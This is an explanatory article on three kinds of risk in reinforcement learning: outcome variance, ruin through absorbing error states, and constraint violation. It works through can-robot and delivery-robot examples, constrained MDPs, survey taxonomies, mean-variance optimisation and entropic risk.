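# Three kinds of risk in reinforcement learning: variance, ruin and constraint violation

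## What does a reinforcement learning agent maximise, and what does the average leave out?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. The goal is nearly always to maximise the average total reward per run, taken over all the runs that the agent's behaviour could produce. Two ways of behaving can have the same average and still differ in how widely their results vary, how likely they are to end in a loss that can't be recovered, and how often they break a limit the operator has set. These risks are hard to control mainly because the average has a convenient mathematical property that most other summaries of the same runs lack.

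### The learning loop

At each time step the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action. The environment responds with a reward, which is a single number, and a new state. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy. A policy may be random, choosing one action 70 per cent of the time and another 30 per cent. Transition probabilities specify how likely each next state is, given the current state and action. States, actions, transition probabilities and rewards together make up a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the current state must contain everything about the past that matters for the future. If a worn battery drains faster than a new one, the state has to include the battery's age.

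Most of what follows uses a small example from the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Sutton and Barto, 2018). A robot collects empty drink cans in an office. It distinguishes only two states, high battery and low battery. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring it one, or, when the battery is low, go back and recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. Searching finds more cans than waiting but drains the battery. If the battery runs out, someone has to rescue the robot, which gives a reward of −3 and returns the battery to high.

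Some tasks break naturally into episodes, such as single games of chess, after which everything starts afresh. Others, like the can robot's, just go on. The return is the total reward from one run, and for tasks without an end it needs a correction, since an endless sum of rewards can be infinite. The usual correction is a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1, which shrinks each reward according to how far off it is:

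G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step for ever adds up to 10. The discount factor also determines how much a distant disaster lowers the return. The chapter describes a pole-balancing task in which the only reward is −1 when the pole falls. With the same γ, a fall on the first step gives a return of −1, while a fall on the fiftieth gives about −0.006.

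The return G is random: two runs of the same policy can give different totals because the batteries drain differently and the cans turn up in different places. The expected return is the mean of G over all the runs the policy could produce, each weighted by its probability. The value of a state under the policy is the expected return from that state onwards. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) uses "return" for the expected sum itself, which hides the distinction between the random return and its mean that matters for risk.

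### The Bellman equation, with numbers

The return from the current state equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the next state. Averaging both sides gives the Bellman equation, in which the value of a state equals the expected next reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state.

Sutton and Barto leave the can robot's probabilities as symbols, so the values here are assumed. A search brings in two cans. A search on a high battery leaves it high 80 per cent of the time and low 20 per cent. A search on a low battery succeeds and leaves it low 90 per cent of the time, and the battery goes flat the other 10 per cent. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

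Take first a policy that searches when the battery is high and recharges when it is low. Recharging earns nothing and always leads back to a high battery, so

v(high) = 2 + 0.9 × [0.8 v(high) + 0.2 v(low)]
v(low) = 0 + 0.9 × v(high)

These are two equations in two unknowns, so we can solve them without simulating a run or listing the possible futures. Substituting the second into the first gives v(high) ≈ 16.9 and v(low) ≈ 15.3.

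Now take the policy that always searches. The first equation stays as it was. The second becomes

v(low) = 0.9 × [2 + 0.9 v(low)] + 0.1 × [−3 + 0.9 v(high)]

and the solution is v(high) ≈ 17.6 and v(low) ≈ 16.2. Searching on a low battery is therefore better on average, and with these numbers no other policy does better still. It also means that the robot goes flat about once every fifteen steps in the long run, where the recharging policy never lets it go flat at all.

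### Why averages are easy and other summaries are not

The recursion works because of two properties of the mean. First, the mean of a sum is the sum of the means, even when the parts depend on each other, so the next reward and everything after it can go into separate terms. Second, when a state leads to several possible next states, the overall mean is the mean of their means, weighted by probability. The calculation therefore needs only one number per state and does not depend on how the return is distributed around that number.

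The expected return leaves out how much returns vary. The simplest measure of this is variance, the average squared distance of the return from its mean, which counts good and bad surprises alike. If every successful search yields exactly two cans, the return from a high battery has a variance of about 1.7 under the recharging policy and about 3.3 under the always-searching policy. Always searching raises the mean by 0.6 but roughly doubles the variance, and the expected return reflects only the higher mean.

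Variance can still be computed step by step if the algorithm stores two numbers for each state, the mean of the return and the mean of its square. The squared return equals the squared next reward, plus a cross term, plus γ² times the squared future return. The mean of this sum depends only on the two numbers for each next state, so the algorithm can use them to compute both numbers for the state before. Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, note that researchers knew this by the 1980s and that it extends to higher powers of the return.

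Quantiles are harder to work with, because no formula can compute a state's quantile from the quantiles of its successors alone. The 10 per cent quantile of the return is the level below which the worst tenth of runs fall, and it is often closer to what an operator wants to know than the variance is. Suppose a state leads with equal chance to X or Y, and Y always returns 10. If X returns 0 with probability 15 per cent and 10 otherwise, the 10 per cent quantile is 0 for X and 10 for Y. A return of 0 occurs in only 7.5 per cent of all runs from the first state, so that state's quantile is 10. If X instead returns 0 half the time, the quantiles of X and Y are unchanged, but a return of 0 now occurs in a quarter of all runs and the first state's quantile drops to 0.

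An agent can learn the whole distribution of the return instead of only its average. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that two actions can have the same expected return and very different risk profiles, and presents a recursion for the distribution alongside the ordinary one for the expected return. Because a distribution is an infinite-dimensional object, existing methods generally approximate it with a limited set of numbers, as Rowland and colleagues explain in *Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2019).

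Even then, computing a risk for a fixed policy is easier than finding the policy that is best by that measure. With the mean, the best action on a low battery does not depend on how the robot got there, because raising the value of one state can never lower the value of the states that lead to it. An algorithm can therefore work backwards, choosing the best action in each state separately. Marthe and colleagues prove that, for undiscounted problems of fixed length, this method finds exact optima only for the mean and for a family of averages taken through an exponential function. It cannot do so for variance or quantiles, even when it tracks the full distribution of returns.

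A policy with a high expected return can still be unsafe. García and Fernández reproduce an example from Heger (1994) in which one policy has an expected return of 311 + 2γ and another has 310 + 2γ. The first policy's return can fall as low as 44 + 2γ, while the second's never falls below its average. An agent that maximises expected return chooses the first policy because its average is higher by 1, even though its return can fall 267 below that average.

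### States with no way out

An absorbing state is one that the agent can never leave. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* uses one as notation for the end of an episode. The state leads only to itself and gives zero reward, so one formula covers both tasks that end and tasks that don't. An absorbing state can also represent a machine that is wrecked beyond repair.

In *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026) describe a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 point per time step. A direct route takes 10 steps through a crowd, with a 1 per cent chance per trip that someone destroys the robot. A safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip and the safe route 80, but a robot that always takes the direct route will almost surely be destroyed eventually.

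This is partly the fault of how the designer sets up the problem, not just of the average. If an episode is one trip, the lost future deliveries fall outside it and don't count towards the return. If an episode is the robot's whole working life, they do count, by an amount that depends on the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.9 per trip, the direct route has an expected return of about 817 and the safe route 800, so the robot still walks into the crowd. Changing only the discount factor, to 0.95, reverses the order, with about 1,497 for the direct route and 1,600 for the safe one.

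### Correct by its objective, unacceptable to its operator

The expected return also does not record unwanted behaviour separately from reward. A cost signal does this with a second number at each step. For the can robot, the cost could be 1 whenever the battery goes flat and 0 otherwise, which comes to about one unit every fifteen steps under the always-searching policy and none under the recharging one. Keeping a separate count does not by itself change what the agent does, but it lets the operator track flat batteries directly, rather than as a small drop in the number of cans, and set a limit on them.

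García and Fernández describe maximising expected return as risk-neutral, because it ignores the variance and everything else about the distribution beyond its mean. A risk-neutral agent can maximise expected return perfectly and still behave in a way its operator would never accept. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) describes a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fares are high enough, the car earns more by driving recklessly, even after paying the fines. The obvious remedy is a higher fine, and a higher penalty does work for the can robot, which does better to recharge once the penalty for a flat battery rises from 3 to above about 4.3. But calculating that threshold requires knowing all the probabilities, which the designer of a real system usually does not. Ray, Achiam and Amodei argue in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement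 Learning* that a designer cannot check before training which penalty will produce the required level of safety. Too small a penalty leaves the agent unsafe, and too large a one may stop it from learning anything.

### Harm while learning and harm afterwards

So far the policy has been fixed. An agent that is still learning has to try actions whose results it does not yet know, and many methods do this by picking some actions at random. OpenAI gives the example of a factory robot arm that flails about at the start of training and could hit someone nearby. The can robot's mistakes are less serious, but it might flatten its battery dozens of times before it learns the recharging policy, which never flattens it.

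Safety during training and safety after deployment need separate measurements. Ray and colleagues recommend scoring an algorithm on the reward its final policy earns, the costs that policy incurs, and the average cost over the whole of training. An algorithm can incur high costs during training and still produce a final policy with low costs. Which of these costs matters depends on where training takes place. Crashes during training do real harm on a road. In a simulator they only use computing time, and the concern is whether the final policy will behave the same way outside it.

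### Chance and ignorance

A bad outcome can come from bad luck in an environment the agent understands, or from the agent's misunderstanding of the environment. Uncertainty due to chance is called aleatoric, and uncertainty due to ignorance is called epistemic. In reinforcement learning, aleatoric uncertainty comes from random rewards, random transitions and the randomness of the policy itself, according to *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026). Epistemic uncertainty comes from too little data. Collecting more data reduces it but, as *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) points out, does not reduce aleatoric uncertainty.

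Suppose the can robot has searched on a low battery ten times and gone flat once. Its best estimate of the failure rate is 10 per cent, which makes searching the better choice. If the true rate is above about 14 per cent, recharging is better, even for an agent that cares only about the average. A robot with a true failure rate of 20 per cent would have exactly one failure in ten searches about 27 per cent of the time, so this record is weak evidence about which choice is better. A few hundred more searches would settle that question, but the robot could still go flat on the next one, because each failure is a matter of chance whatever the rate.

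*Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses separate distributions for luck and ignorance. For any one assumed failure rate, luck produces a distribution of returns, and the mean of that distribution is a single value. If the failure rate is uncertain, the value is uncertain too, and a second distribution, over possible values, describes that ignorance.

Confusing chance with ignorance is harmful in either direction. Some agents earn an extra reward for visiting situations they predict badly, on the assumption that they can learn something there. Such an agent may stay in front of a television showing random noise, since the noise never becomes predictable. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) treats this as a classic failure, in which the agent mistakes chance for ignorance. The opposite mistake is probably more dangerous for safety. An agent that has never seen a rare accident,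 and takes its own record for the true odds, will estimate the probability of that accident as zero, and any measure of risk computed from that record will also be too low.

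## How do variance, ruin and constraint violation differ?

A delivery robot with a choice of four routes can show each of the three risks separately. Baumann and colleagues described two of the routes, the safe one and the one through the crowd. The drawbridge and the forbidden shortcut are additions to their example. As in the original, the robot scores 100 points per delivery minus 1 per time step, with a minimum of 0. Each trip counts as one run, and all the probabilities are known.

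The drawbridge route takes 2 steps when the bridge is down and 38 when it is up, and each happens half the time. The shortcut takes 5 steps, all on ground the operator has put off limits.

| Route | Return per trip | Mean | Variance | Chance of destruction | Prohibited steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 80 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drawbridge | 98 or 62 | 80 | 324 | 0 | 0 |
| Crowd | 90, or 0 if destroyed | 89.1 | about 80 | 1% | 0 |
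| Shortcut | 95 | 95 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

### Three definitions

Outcome variance is E[(G − E[G])²], where G is the return. Every drawbridge trip has a return 18 points from the mean of 80, so the variance is 18², or 324.

Ruin depends on which states the agent can reach. Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, mark some states as error states and define the risk of a policy as the probability of ever entering one:

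ρ(x) = P(the run enters an error state, given that it starts in x)

Their motivating case is a chemical plant that may explode if the temperature or pressure gets too high. The return is the plant's yield, and they think it inappropriate to count an explosion as lost yield when lives are at stake. A run ends when the agent enters an error state, but it also ends when the agent reaches its goal, so they keep a separate set of harmless terminal states. An absorbing state is therefore ruin only if it cuts off rewards the agent could otherwise have earned. ρ is 0.01 per trip on the crowd route and 0 on the other three.

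A constraint violation requires a cost signal and a limit. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, give the usual form:

maximise E[Σ γᵗrₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ d

Here rₜ and cₜ are the reward and cost at step t, and d is the limit. A decision problem of this form is called a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). With a cost of 1 per prohibited step and no discounting, each shortcut trip has a total cost of 5. Every shortcut trip is a violation if the operator sets d at 0, but none is if d is 5, even though the robot does the same thing in both cases.

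The limit may apply to each run or each step instead of the average. A robot that takes the shortcut on one trip in five, and the safe route otherwise, averages 1 prohibited step per trip. That satisfies an average limit of 1, but each shortcut trip breaks a per-trip limit of 1.

### Three tests

| Risk | Does repetition average the harm away? | Does the harm end future reward? | Does the limit come from outside the reward? |
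|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome variance | Yes | No | No |
| Ruin | No | Yes | No |
| Constraint violation | No | Not necessarily | Yes |

Half of all drawbridge trips return less than 75, but the average over 100 trips falls below 75 only about 0.3 per cent of the time. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is 18 for one trip and 1.8 for the average of 100. The average varies less because the trips are independent and their returns add up, but this can fail when gains and losses compound. The standard deviation of the total still grows, to 180 over 100 trips, so variance may still matter to an operator with small reserves. Repetition does not reduce the risk on the other two risky routes. Each trip through the crowd brings a new chance of destruction, and 100 trips by the shortcut include 500 steps on prohibited ground.

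The drawbridge and the crowd differ more directly in their effect on future reward. A slow crossing through the crowd doesn't change what the robot can earn on later trips, whereas a robot destroyed at the drawbridge earns nothing more. The shortcut, like the crowd, doesn't reduce what the robot can earn later, so it could keep collecting 95 points a trip for ever.

Finally, constraint violation depends on a limit that someone sets, whereas variance and the chance of ruin depend only on the environment, the rewards and the policy. A return of 95 does not show that the robot crossed ground that was off limits. An operator can also cap variance or the chance of ruin, but both quantities exist without a cap.

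Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that an operator usually can't write the limit into the reward if the new reward has to rank every pair of policies as the original task does. They show that several signals can be combined into one reward only as a weighted sum. A weighted sum applies the same penalty to every prohibited step, while a limit treats the step that crosses it differently from the one before. The exceptions are degenerate cases, such as a limit that every policy meets or that no policy meets.

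Under a less demanding standard, where the reward only has to make one chosen policy optimal, they find that a suitable reward always exists, provided the policy is deterministic and does not change over time. But a designer who already knew the right policy would have little reason to train an agent to find it.

### Why variance is a poor guide to ruin

The crowd is less risky than the drawbridge when measured by variance, about 80 compared with 324, even though only the crowd can destroy the robot. Variance weights each squared distance from the mean by its probability. Destruction leaves the return 89.1 points below the mean, but it adds only about 79 to the variance because its probability is one in a hundred. The crowd would have to destroy the robot on about one trip in 24 for its variance to match the drawbridge's. García and Fernández list this among the general weaknesses of variance,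 which can understate the danger of unlikely but severe events.

Geibel and Wysotzki found a similar problem in a grid of 36 squares, with error states along two edges and two goals worth 1 point each. Each move has a 21 per cent chance of going in the wrong direction. A policy that heads for the error states as fast as possible has no higher variance than one that heads for the goals as fast as possible. The worst case doesn't distinguish the two policies either, because every policy on the grid has the same worst outcome.

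The probability of entering an error state does distinguish these policies. The policy with the lowest risk earned less reward, with an estimated average value of 0.442 compared with 0.46 for the policy that maximised value. From some squares, the lower-risk policy takes the agent to the farther goal instead of a nearby one beside the error states.

### Severe losses that are not ruin

Suppose someone in the crowd steals the parcel instead of destroying the robot. The trip still returns 0 with probability 0.01 and 90 otherwise, so every measure computed from the returns of single trips, including the mean, the variance and the quantiles, is unchanged. But the robot goes out again the next day, and its long-run average is 89.1 points per trip. A robot that someone will eventually destroy has a long-run average of 0, because it makes only a finite number of deliveries. The theft is an example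 of tail risk, which covers the size and frequency of the worst outcomes whether or not the agent can continue.

Some definitions conflate the size of a loss with whether the agent can recover from it. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) contrasts Geibel's error states with an approach by Hans and colleagues, who treat a transition as fatal if its reward falls below a threshold. If a whole trip is treated as one transition, a slow drawbridge crossing counts as fatal when the threshold is 70, but the robot's destruction does not when the threshold is below 0, since a destroyed robot scores exactly 0.

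In *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Villalobos-Arias and colleagues rate risks on two separate scales, severity and interference. Severity is how badly the harm affects whoever or whatever suffers it, from no real-world effect to death or complete destruction. Interference is how the risk affects the agent's ability to reach its goal. It is reversible if the agent can still reach the goal at no loss, irreversible if it can do so only with a lower final reward, and blocking if it cannot reach the goal at all. Ruin is closest to blocking interference, because an agent can still reach its goal after irreversible interference. The researchers found 178 separate risk factors in the 72 papers they reviewed, and classed 57 as reversible, 74 as irreversible and 47 as blocking.

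A robot that knocks down a pedestrian and drives on may kill someone without losing any of its own future reward, so the collision is not ruin for the agent. Unless the reward already accounts for harm to pedestrians, the operator has to rule out such collisions with a separate constraint. Experiments seldom deal with such cases. The main target was the agent itself in 148 of the 178 risk factors, and another person, vehicle or agent in only 10.

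Whether a robot's destruction counts as ruin also depends on whose future the operator is counting. It is ruin for the robot, but a fleet owner who can replace a robot for 500 points loses an average of 5 points per crowd trip to destruction, and that loss averages out over the fleet.

Ruin can begin well before the final event. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021) distinguishes a patient's final outcome from the dead-end states that lead up to a bad one. In a dead end, no treatment can bring about recovery, and every path stays in dead ends until the bad outcome. An agent that learns to recognise only death will therefore recognise ruin too late to prevent it. The opposite of a dead end is a rescue state, from which a good outcome is certain if the right treatments follow, although a patient can still slip out of it.

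### How surveys divide the field

The division into variance, ruin and constraint violation is a way of organising the field and not an agreed standard. García and Fernández wrote in 2015 that safe reinforcement learning lacked an established taxonomy, and proposed one based on what a method changes. Their first branch changes the objective, and it has four groups:

- Worst-case criteria choose the policy whose worst possible return is highest.
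- Risk-sensitive criteria trade the average return against a measure of risk.
- Constrained criteria maximise the average return subject to limits.
- The remaining criteria come largely from finance, such as value-at-risk, which is a quantile of the losses.

The second branch changes how the agent explores without changing the objective. The designer can supply outside knowledge, through a head start, demonstrations or a teacher's advice, or use a measure of risk to decide which actions the agent tries.

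This taxonomy classifies remedies, so the same harm can appear in several groups. Risk-sensitive methods can penalise variance, and constrained methods can limit it. Ruin appears in the risk-sensitive group when the agent weighs its return against the probability of an error state, and in the constrained group when the policy must preserve a way back to the starting state. Surveys can also place the same method in different groups. García and Fernández classify Geibel and Wysotzki's method as risk-sensitive because it maximises a weighted sum of return and risk. Kushwaha and colleagues, who restate the same four groups, use it as their example of a constrained criterion. Both labels fit because the algorithm adjusts the weight in that sum to keep the risk below a threshold.

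Villalobos-Arias and colleagues sorted their 72 papers, published between 2017 and August 2022, by this scheme. The constrained criterion was the most common single approach, with 18 papers, and none used a worst-case criterion. They found no general definition of risk in the literature, and drew up 13 types of risk factor. These include variance in rewards (10 cases), death states (32), constraints (20) and costs (16), which roughly match the three risks. Others, such as adversaries and random starting positions, are dangers that could lead to any of the three.

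A gap in their data matters more for ruin than the choice of labels. They found no risk factor with a probability below 1 per cent, although they could not assign a frequency to 35 of the 178. The crowd route's disaster, with a probability of exactly 1 per cent, is therefore about as rare as any in these experiments, but real operators often have to worry about much rarer ones.

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) classifies only constraints, and distinguishes seven common ways to state one. It also mentions limits on the variance of the return and the requirement that an agent can always get back to a safe starting state, but its theoretical framework leaves these out. Within the constrained approach, variance and ruin are therefore two more things to limit.

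Skalse and Abate also use three classes, but theirs are multi-objective tasks, which include constrained ones; risk-sensitive tasks; and modal tasks, which judge an agent partly by what it could have done. Their example of a modal task is an instruction that the agent should always be able to return to its starting state. This is close to avoiding ruin but not the same, since a robot that moved permanently to a richer delivery district would break the instruction and earn more than before.

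### Where the categories overlap

The three tests classify harms, but an algorithm can express one kind of harm in the mathematical form of another. The simplest example is a limit on variance, which turns a measure of spread into a constraint. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) instead limits the probability that total cost exceeds a set level. It enforces this constraint with Cantelli's inequality, which bounds the probability using only the cost's mean and variance. If the cost of a run has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, the probability that it reaches 5 is at most 10 per cent.

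A designer can also treat a violation as if it were ruin. Geibel and Wysotzki's main application is a tank that feeds a distillation column, where the liquid's level and composition must stay within set ranges. Leaving a range need not destroy anything, but they end the run at the first violation because their constraint concerns only whether a violation ever occurs. Kushwaha and colleagues describe the same approach for limits that must hold at every step, where any violation leads to an absorbing failure state and a heavy penalty.

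Ruin can also be expressed as a cost. Geibel and Wysotzki assign a cost of 1 when the agent enters an error state and 0 at all other times. The total cost of a run is then either 1 or 0, so the expected cost equals the probability of ruin. Any method that keeps the expected cost within a chosen limit can therefore, in principle, keep the probability of ruin within that limit.

The expected cost equals the probability of ruin only without discounting. Geibel and Wysotzki note that the discounted cost can never exceed that probability, and it can be far lower. With a discount factor of 0.9 per trip, a robot that always goes through the crowd has an expected discounted cost of about 0.09. An operator who set the limit at 0.1 would approve that policy, although someone is almost certain to destroy the robot eventually.

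## How can an agent be made to prefer steadier returns?

The safe route and the drawbridge both average 80 points per trip, so an agent that maximises expected return has no reason to prefer either. To prefer the safe route, it needs an objective that falls as the spread of returns grows. The most direct objective subtracts the variance from the expected return, but the policy with the best trade-off between the two is hard to find. An exponential score avoids part of that difficulty but introduces numerical problems.

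### Computing the variance of a fixed policy

Let G be the return from state s, r the next reward, s′ the next state and G′ the return from s′. Squaring G = r + γG′ gives

G² = r² + 2γrG′ + γ²G′²

For a given r and s′, the average of G′ is v(s′), by the Markov property. If m(s) is the average of G² from state s, then

m(s) = E[r² + 2γr v(s′) + γ²m(s′)]

The variance is m(s) − v(s)². Substituting and rearranging gives a recursion for the variance itself:

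Var(s) = Var(r + γv(s′)) + γ²E[Var(s′)]

The term Var(r + γv(s′)) measures how much the next step can change the agent's prospects, and γ²E[Var(s′)] is the uncertainty left after that step. Under the can robot's recharging policy, a search on a high battery always earns 2 and leads to a state worth 16.95 with probability 0.8 or 15.25 with probability 0.2. The next step therefore adds 0.9² × 0.8 × 0.2 × 1.70² ≈ 0.37 to the variance. All later steps bring the total to about 1.7.

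Matthew Sobel published formulas of this kind for discounted returns in 1982. They evaluate a policy but don't find a good one, and *Mean-Variance Optimization of Discrete Time Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2017) notes that Sobel's paper gave no optimisation algorithm. Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor derived the equivalent formulas for undiscounted episodes in *Policy Gradients with Variance Related Risk Criteria* (2012).

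### Trading the mean against the variance

The simplest mean-variance objective is

maximise E[G] − λ Var(G)

where λ (lambda) is the number of points of average return that the operator would give up to remove one unit of variance. Any positive λ puts the safe route above the drawbridge. The crowd route averages 9.1 points more than the safe one, with a variance of about 80, so the agent keeps choosing it until λ exceeds about 0.11.

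An operator can instead cap the variance and maximise the mean, or maximise the Sharpe ratio, a measure from finance that divides the mean by the standard deviation. A weakness of the Sharpe ratio is that it is infinite for any positive return with no variance, so a robot certain to earn 1 point per trip would beat both the drawbridge and the crowd.

Tamar and colleagues compared these objectives on a simulated portfolio. At each step the investor could put a fixed share of the cash into an asset that paid a varying interest rate, could not be sold until it matured and might default. The rest of the cash earned a fixed rate. Maximising the average gain alone produced a risky policy, which had a higher average gain than the policy trained with variance capped at 20. The policy with the best Sharpe ratio almost never bought the risky asset, and the researchers suggested that other measures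 might be more prudent.

### Estimating the gradient from runs

An agent that doesn't know the probabilities has to learn from sampled runs. A policy-gradient method gives the policy adjustable parameters and moves them in the direction that appears to improve the objective. For each run it computes a vector z, the direction that would have made the run's actions more likely. The average of Gz is the gradient of E[G], so runs with high returns make their own actions more likely in future. For the variance, the gradient is

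∇Var(G) = E[G²z] − 2E[G]E[Gz]

The product E[G]E[Gz] is difficult to estimate because no single run can give an unbiased estimate of it, meaning one that is right on average. The drawbridge shows the same problem in a simpler form. Its mean return is 80, and 80² is 6,400, but the squares of the two possible returns, 98 and 62, average 6,724. The error of 324 is the variance that the agent is trying to measure. Multiplying the returns of two independent trips removes the error, because the four equally likely products average 6,400.

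The error in the gradient is worse. If the agent uses one run for both factors, its gradient estimate becomes G²z − 2G²z = −G²z. An agent that follows this estimate to reduce the variance will on average increase E[G²].

One remedy is to run the same policy twice, taking G from one run and Gz from the other. Buffet, Pietquin and Weng (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describe a similar remedy by Baird for a bias in learning values, where the agent draws two next states from the same state. Baird's version needs a simulator that can go back to that state, while running the policy twice only requires starting another episode.

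Tamar and colleagues instead use one run at a time to update estimates of the mean and variance. They update these estimates quickly and the policy slowly, so the estimates can settle before the policy has changed much. They prove that the method converges to a local optimum, where no small change to the policy improves the objective. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (Panda, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh later extended the convergence guarantees to discounted returns.

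### Plans that the agent later abandons

When an agent maximizes expected return, the best plan at the start is still the best plan halfway through. This can fail when the objective includes variance. *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2011) gives an example in which an agent can either stop at once with a return of 0 or accept a gamble that pays 0 or 1 with equal probability. If it gambles, it then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1.

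Suppose the agent must keep the variance of its return at zero. It can gamble, then choose the reward of 1 if the gamble paid 0 and the reward of 0 if the gamble paid 1. The return is then always 1. But after a winning gamble, this plan makes the agent turn down a point. Nothing random remains at that stage, so an agent that replanned would take the point and finish with 2.

The law of total variance explains the conflict:

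Var(G) = E[Var(G | first reward)] + Var(E[G | first reward])

If the agent always takes the second point, its return is 1 or 2. The return doesn't vary within either branch, so its variance of 0.25 comes entirely from the difference between the branches. At the start, the agent can shrink that difference by planning to give up reward in the lucky branch. Once it is in the lucky branch, the other branch no longer affects its future return, so it no longer has a reason to give up the reward. This conflict is called time inconsistency.

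The same thing happens with a softer penalty. The plan that turns down the free point scores 1, and the plan that always takes the second point scores 1.5 − 0.25λ, so turning it down is better, judged from the start, whenever λ is above 2. Mannor and Tsitsiklis warn that an agent with unexpectedly large early rewards may seek losses to keep its variance small. For example, a delivery robot with this objective might deliberately work slowly all afternoon after an unexpectedly productive morning.

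Time inconsistency also means that the agent has to keep track of its total reward so far, because the zero-variance plan depends on what the gamble paid. If its policy depends only on the current state and the time, the agent can avoid all variance only by refusing the gamble, which gives a return of 0.

A recursion for the variance therefore doesn't give a recursion for the best policy. *Policy Evaluation with Variance Related Risk Criteria in Markov Decision Processes* (2013) notes that an algorithm could still use a variance estimate to improve each action separately. It questions whether this would help, because earlier work had found problems with such steps for related objectives.

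### Why the best trade-off is hard to find

Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that, even for an agent that knows every probability, deciding whether some policy achieves a given mean return without exceeding a given variance is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves an NP-hard problem in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

The proof turns a puzzle known to be hard into a decision problem for an agent. The puzzle is to split a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. In the decision problem, a fair coin either ends the run with a return of 0 or sends the agent through a row of states, one for each number, where it can gain or lose that many points. The variance is zero only if the gains and losses cancel exactly. For 8, 5, 4, 3 and 2, the agent can gain 8 and 3 and lose 5, 4 and 2. Any method that could always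 find a zero-variance policy quickly would also solve every such puzzle quickly.

The problem is easier if the rewards are small whole numbers and the policy can depend on the running total. An algorithm can then list every possible total and find an approximately best trade-off in reasonable time. It uses E[G] and E[G²] instead of the variance because both are weighted sums over outcomes. Small numbers don't help if the policy can depend only on the state and the time. *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) described the problem for total reward over a fixed number of steps as still lacking an efficient method.

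Policy-gradient methods avoid the exact search, but they can get stuck at a local optimum. Tamar and colleagues give an example with two steps, each of which gains or loses 1 point. The agent can get −2, 0 or 2 with no variance, but any mean between these values requires random choices. Suppose the agent loses a point on the first step and gains one on the second, for a total of 0. If it instead gains a point on the first step with probability p, the mean rises to 2p and the variance to 4p(1 − p). With λ = 1 and p = 0.1, the score falls from 0 to −0.16. A method that makes small changes to the policy therefore stays at 0, although the agent could get 2 with certainty.

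### An exponential score

Entropic risk replaces the mean with

−(1/β) log E[exp(−βG)]

where a positive β (beta) makes the agent risk-averse. The exponential gives bad returns more weight than good ones, and the logarithm turns the result back into points. A certain return of 80 scores 80 whatever β is. For small β the score expands into

E[G] − (β/2)Var(G) + …

so it behaves like a mean-variance objective with λ = β/2. The terms left out depend on the shape of the distribution, and the next one penalises a long tail of bad outcomes. The routes show when those terms matter. The columns marked "approx." use only the mean and variance.

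| Route | Mean | β = 0.01 | β = 0.01, approx. | β = 0.05 | β = 0.05, approx. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Drawbridge | 80 | 78.4 | 78.4 | 72.8 | 71.9 |
| Crowd | 89.1 | 88.6 | 88.7 | 77.3 | 87.1 |

At β = 0.01 the approximation is good and the crowd ranks first. The crowd drops below the safe route at a β of roughly 0.045. At β = 0.05 the approximation misses this change because it rates the crowd almost 10 points too high. At that β, a return of 0 has about 90 times the weight of a return of 90, so the one trip in a hundred that destroys the robot makes up nearly half of the average inside the logarithm. The harmless drawbridge ranks below the crowd at both values of β.

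Choosing β is awkward because the right value depends on the units of reward. If points were counted in hundreds, β would have to be 100 times as large to produce the same behaviour. Tamar and colleagues preferred variance partly because people seem to understand how to use it, while the right β is not intuitive.

The main attraction of the exponential is that it turns sums into products. Define Z(s) = E[exp(−βG)] for runs that start in s. Without discounting,

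Z(s) = E[exp(−βr) Z(s′)]

and the score of the state is −(1/β) log Z(s). This is a multiplicative version of the Bellman equation, which goes back to work by Howard and Matheson in 1972. Reward that the agent has already earned multiplies every option by the same factor, so it can't change which option is best. In the two-stage gamble, an agent with this objective takes the free point whatever happened first. This is why exponential averages belong to the small family for which Marthe and colleagues found that working backwards gives exact optima.

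Discounting breaks this property. The factor γ enters the exponent, so a plan made at the start applies a risk aversion of β to the whole return, γβ to what follows the first step, γ²β to what follows the second, and so on. An agent that repeated the calculation later with the full β could depart from the original plan. Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, instead apply the entropic score at every step to the value of the next state. This restores a Bellman equation, but it changes the objective from the risk of the whole run to the risk at each step. The agent becomes more reluctant to enter dangerous states, which the operator may want or may find too cautious.

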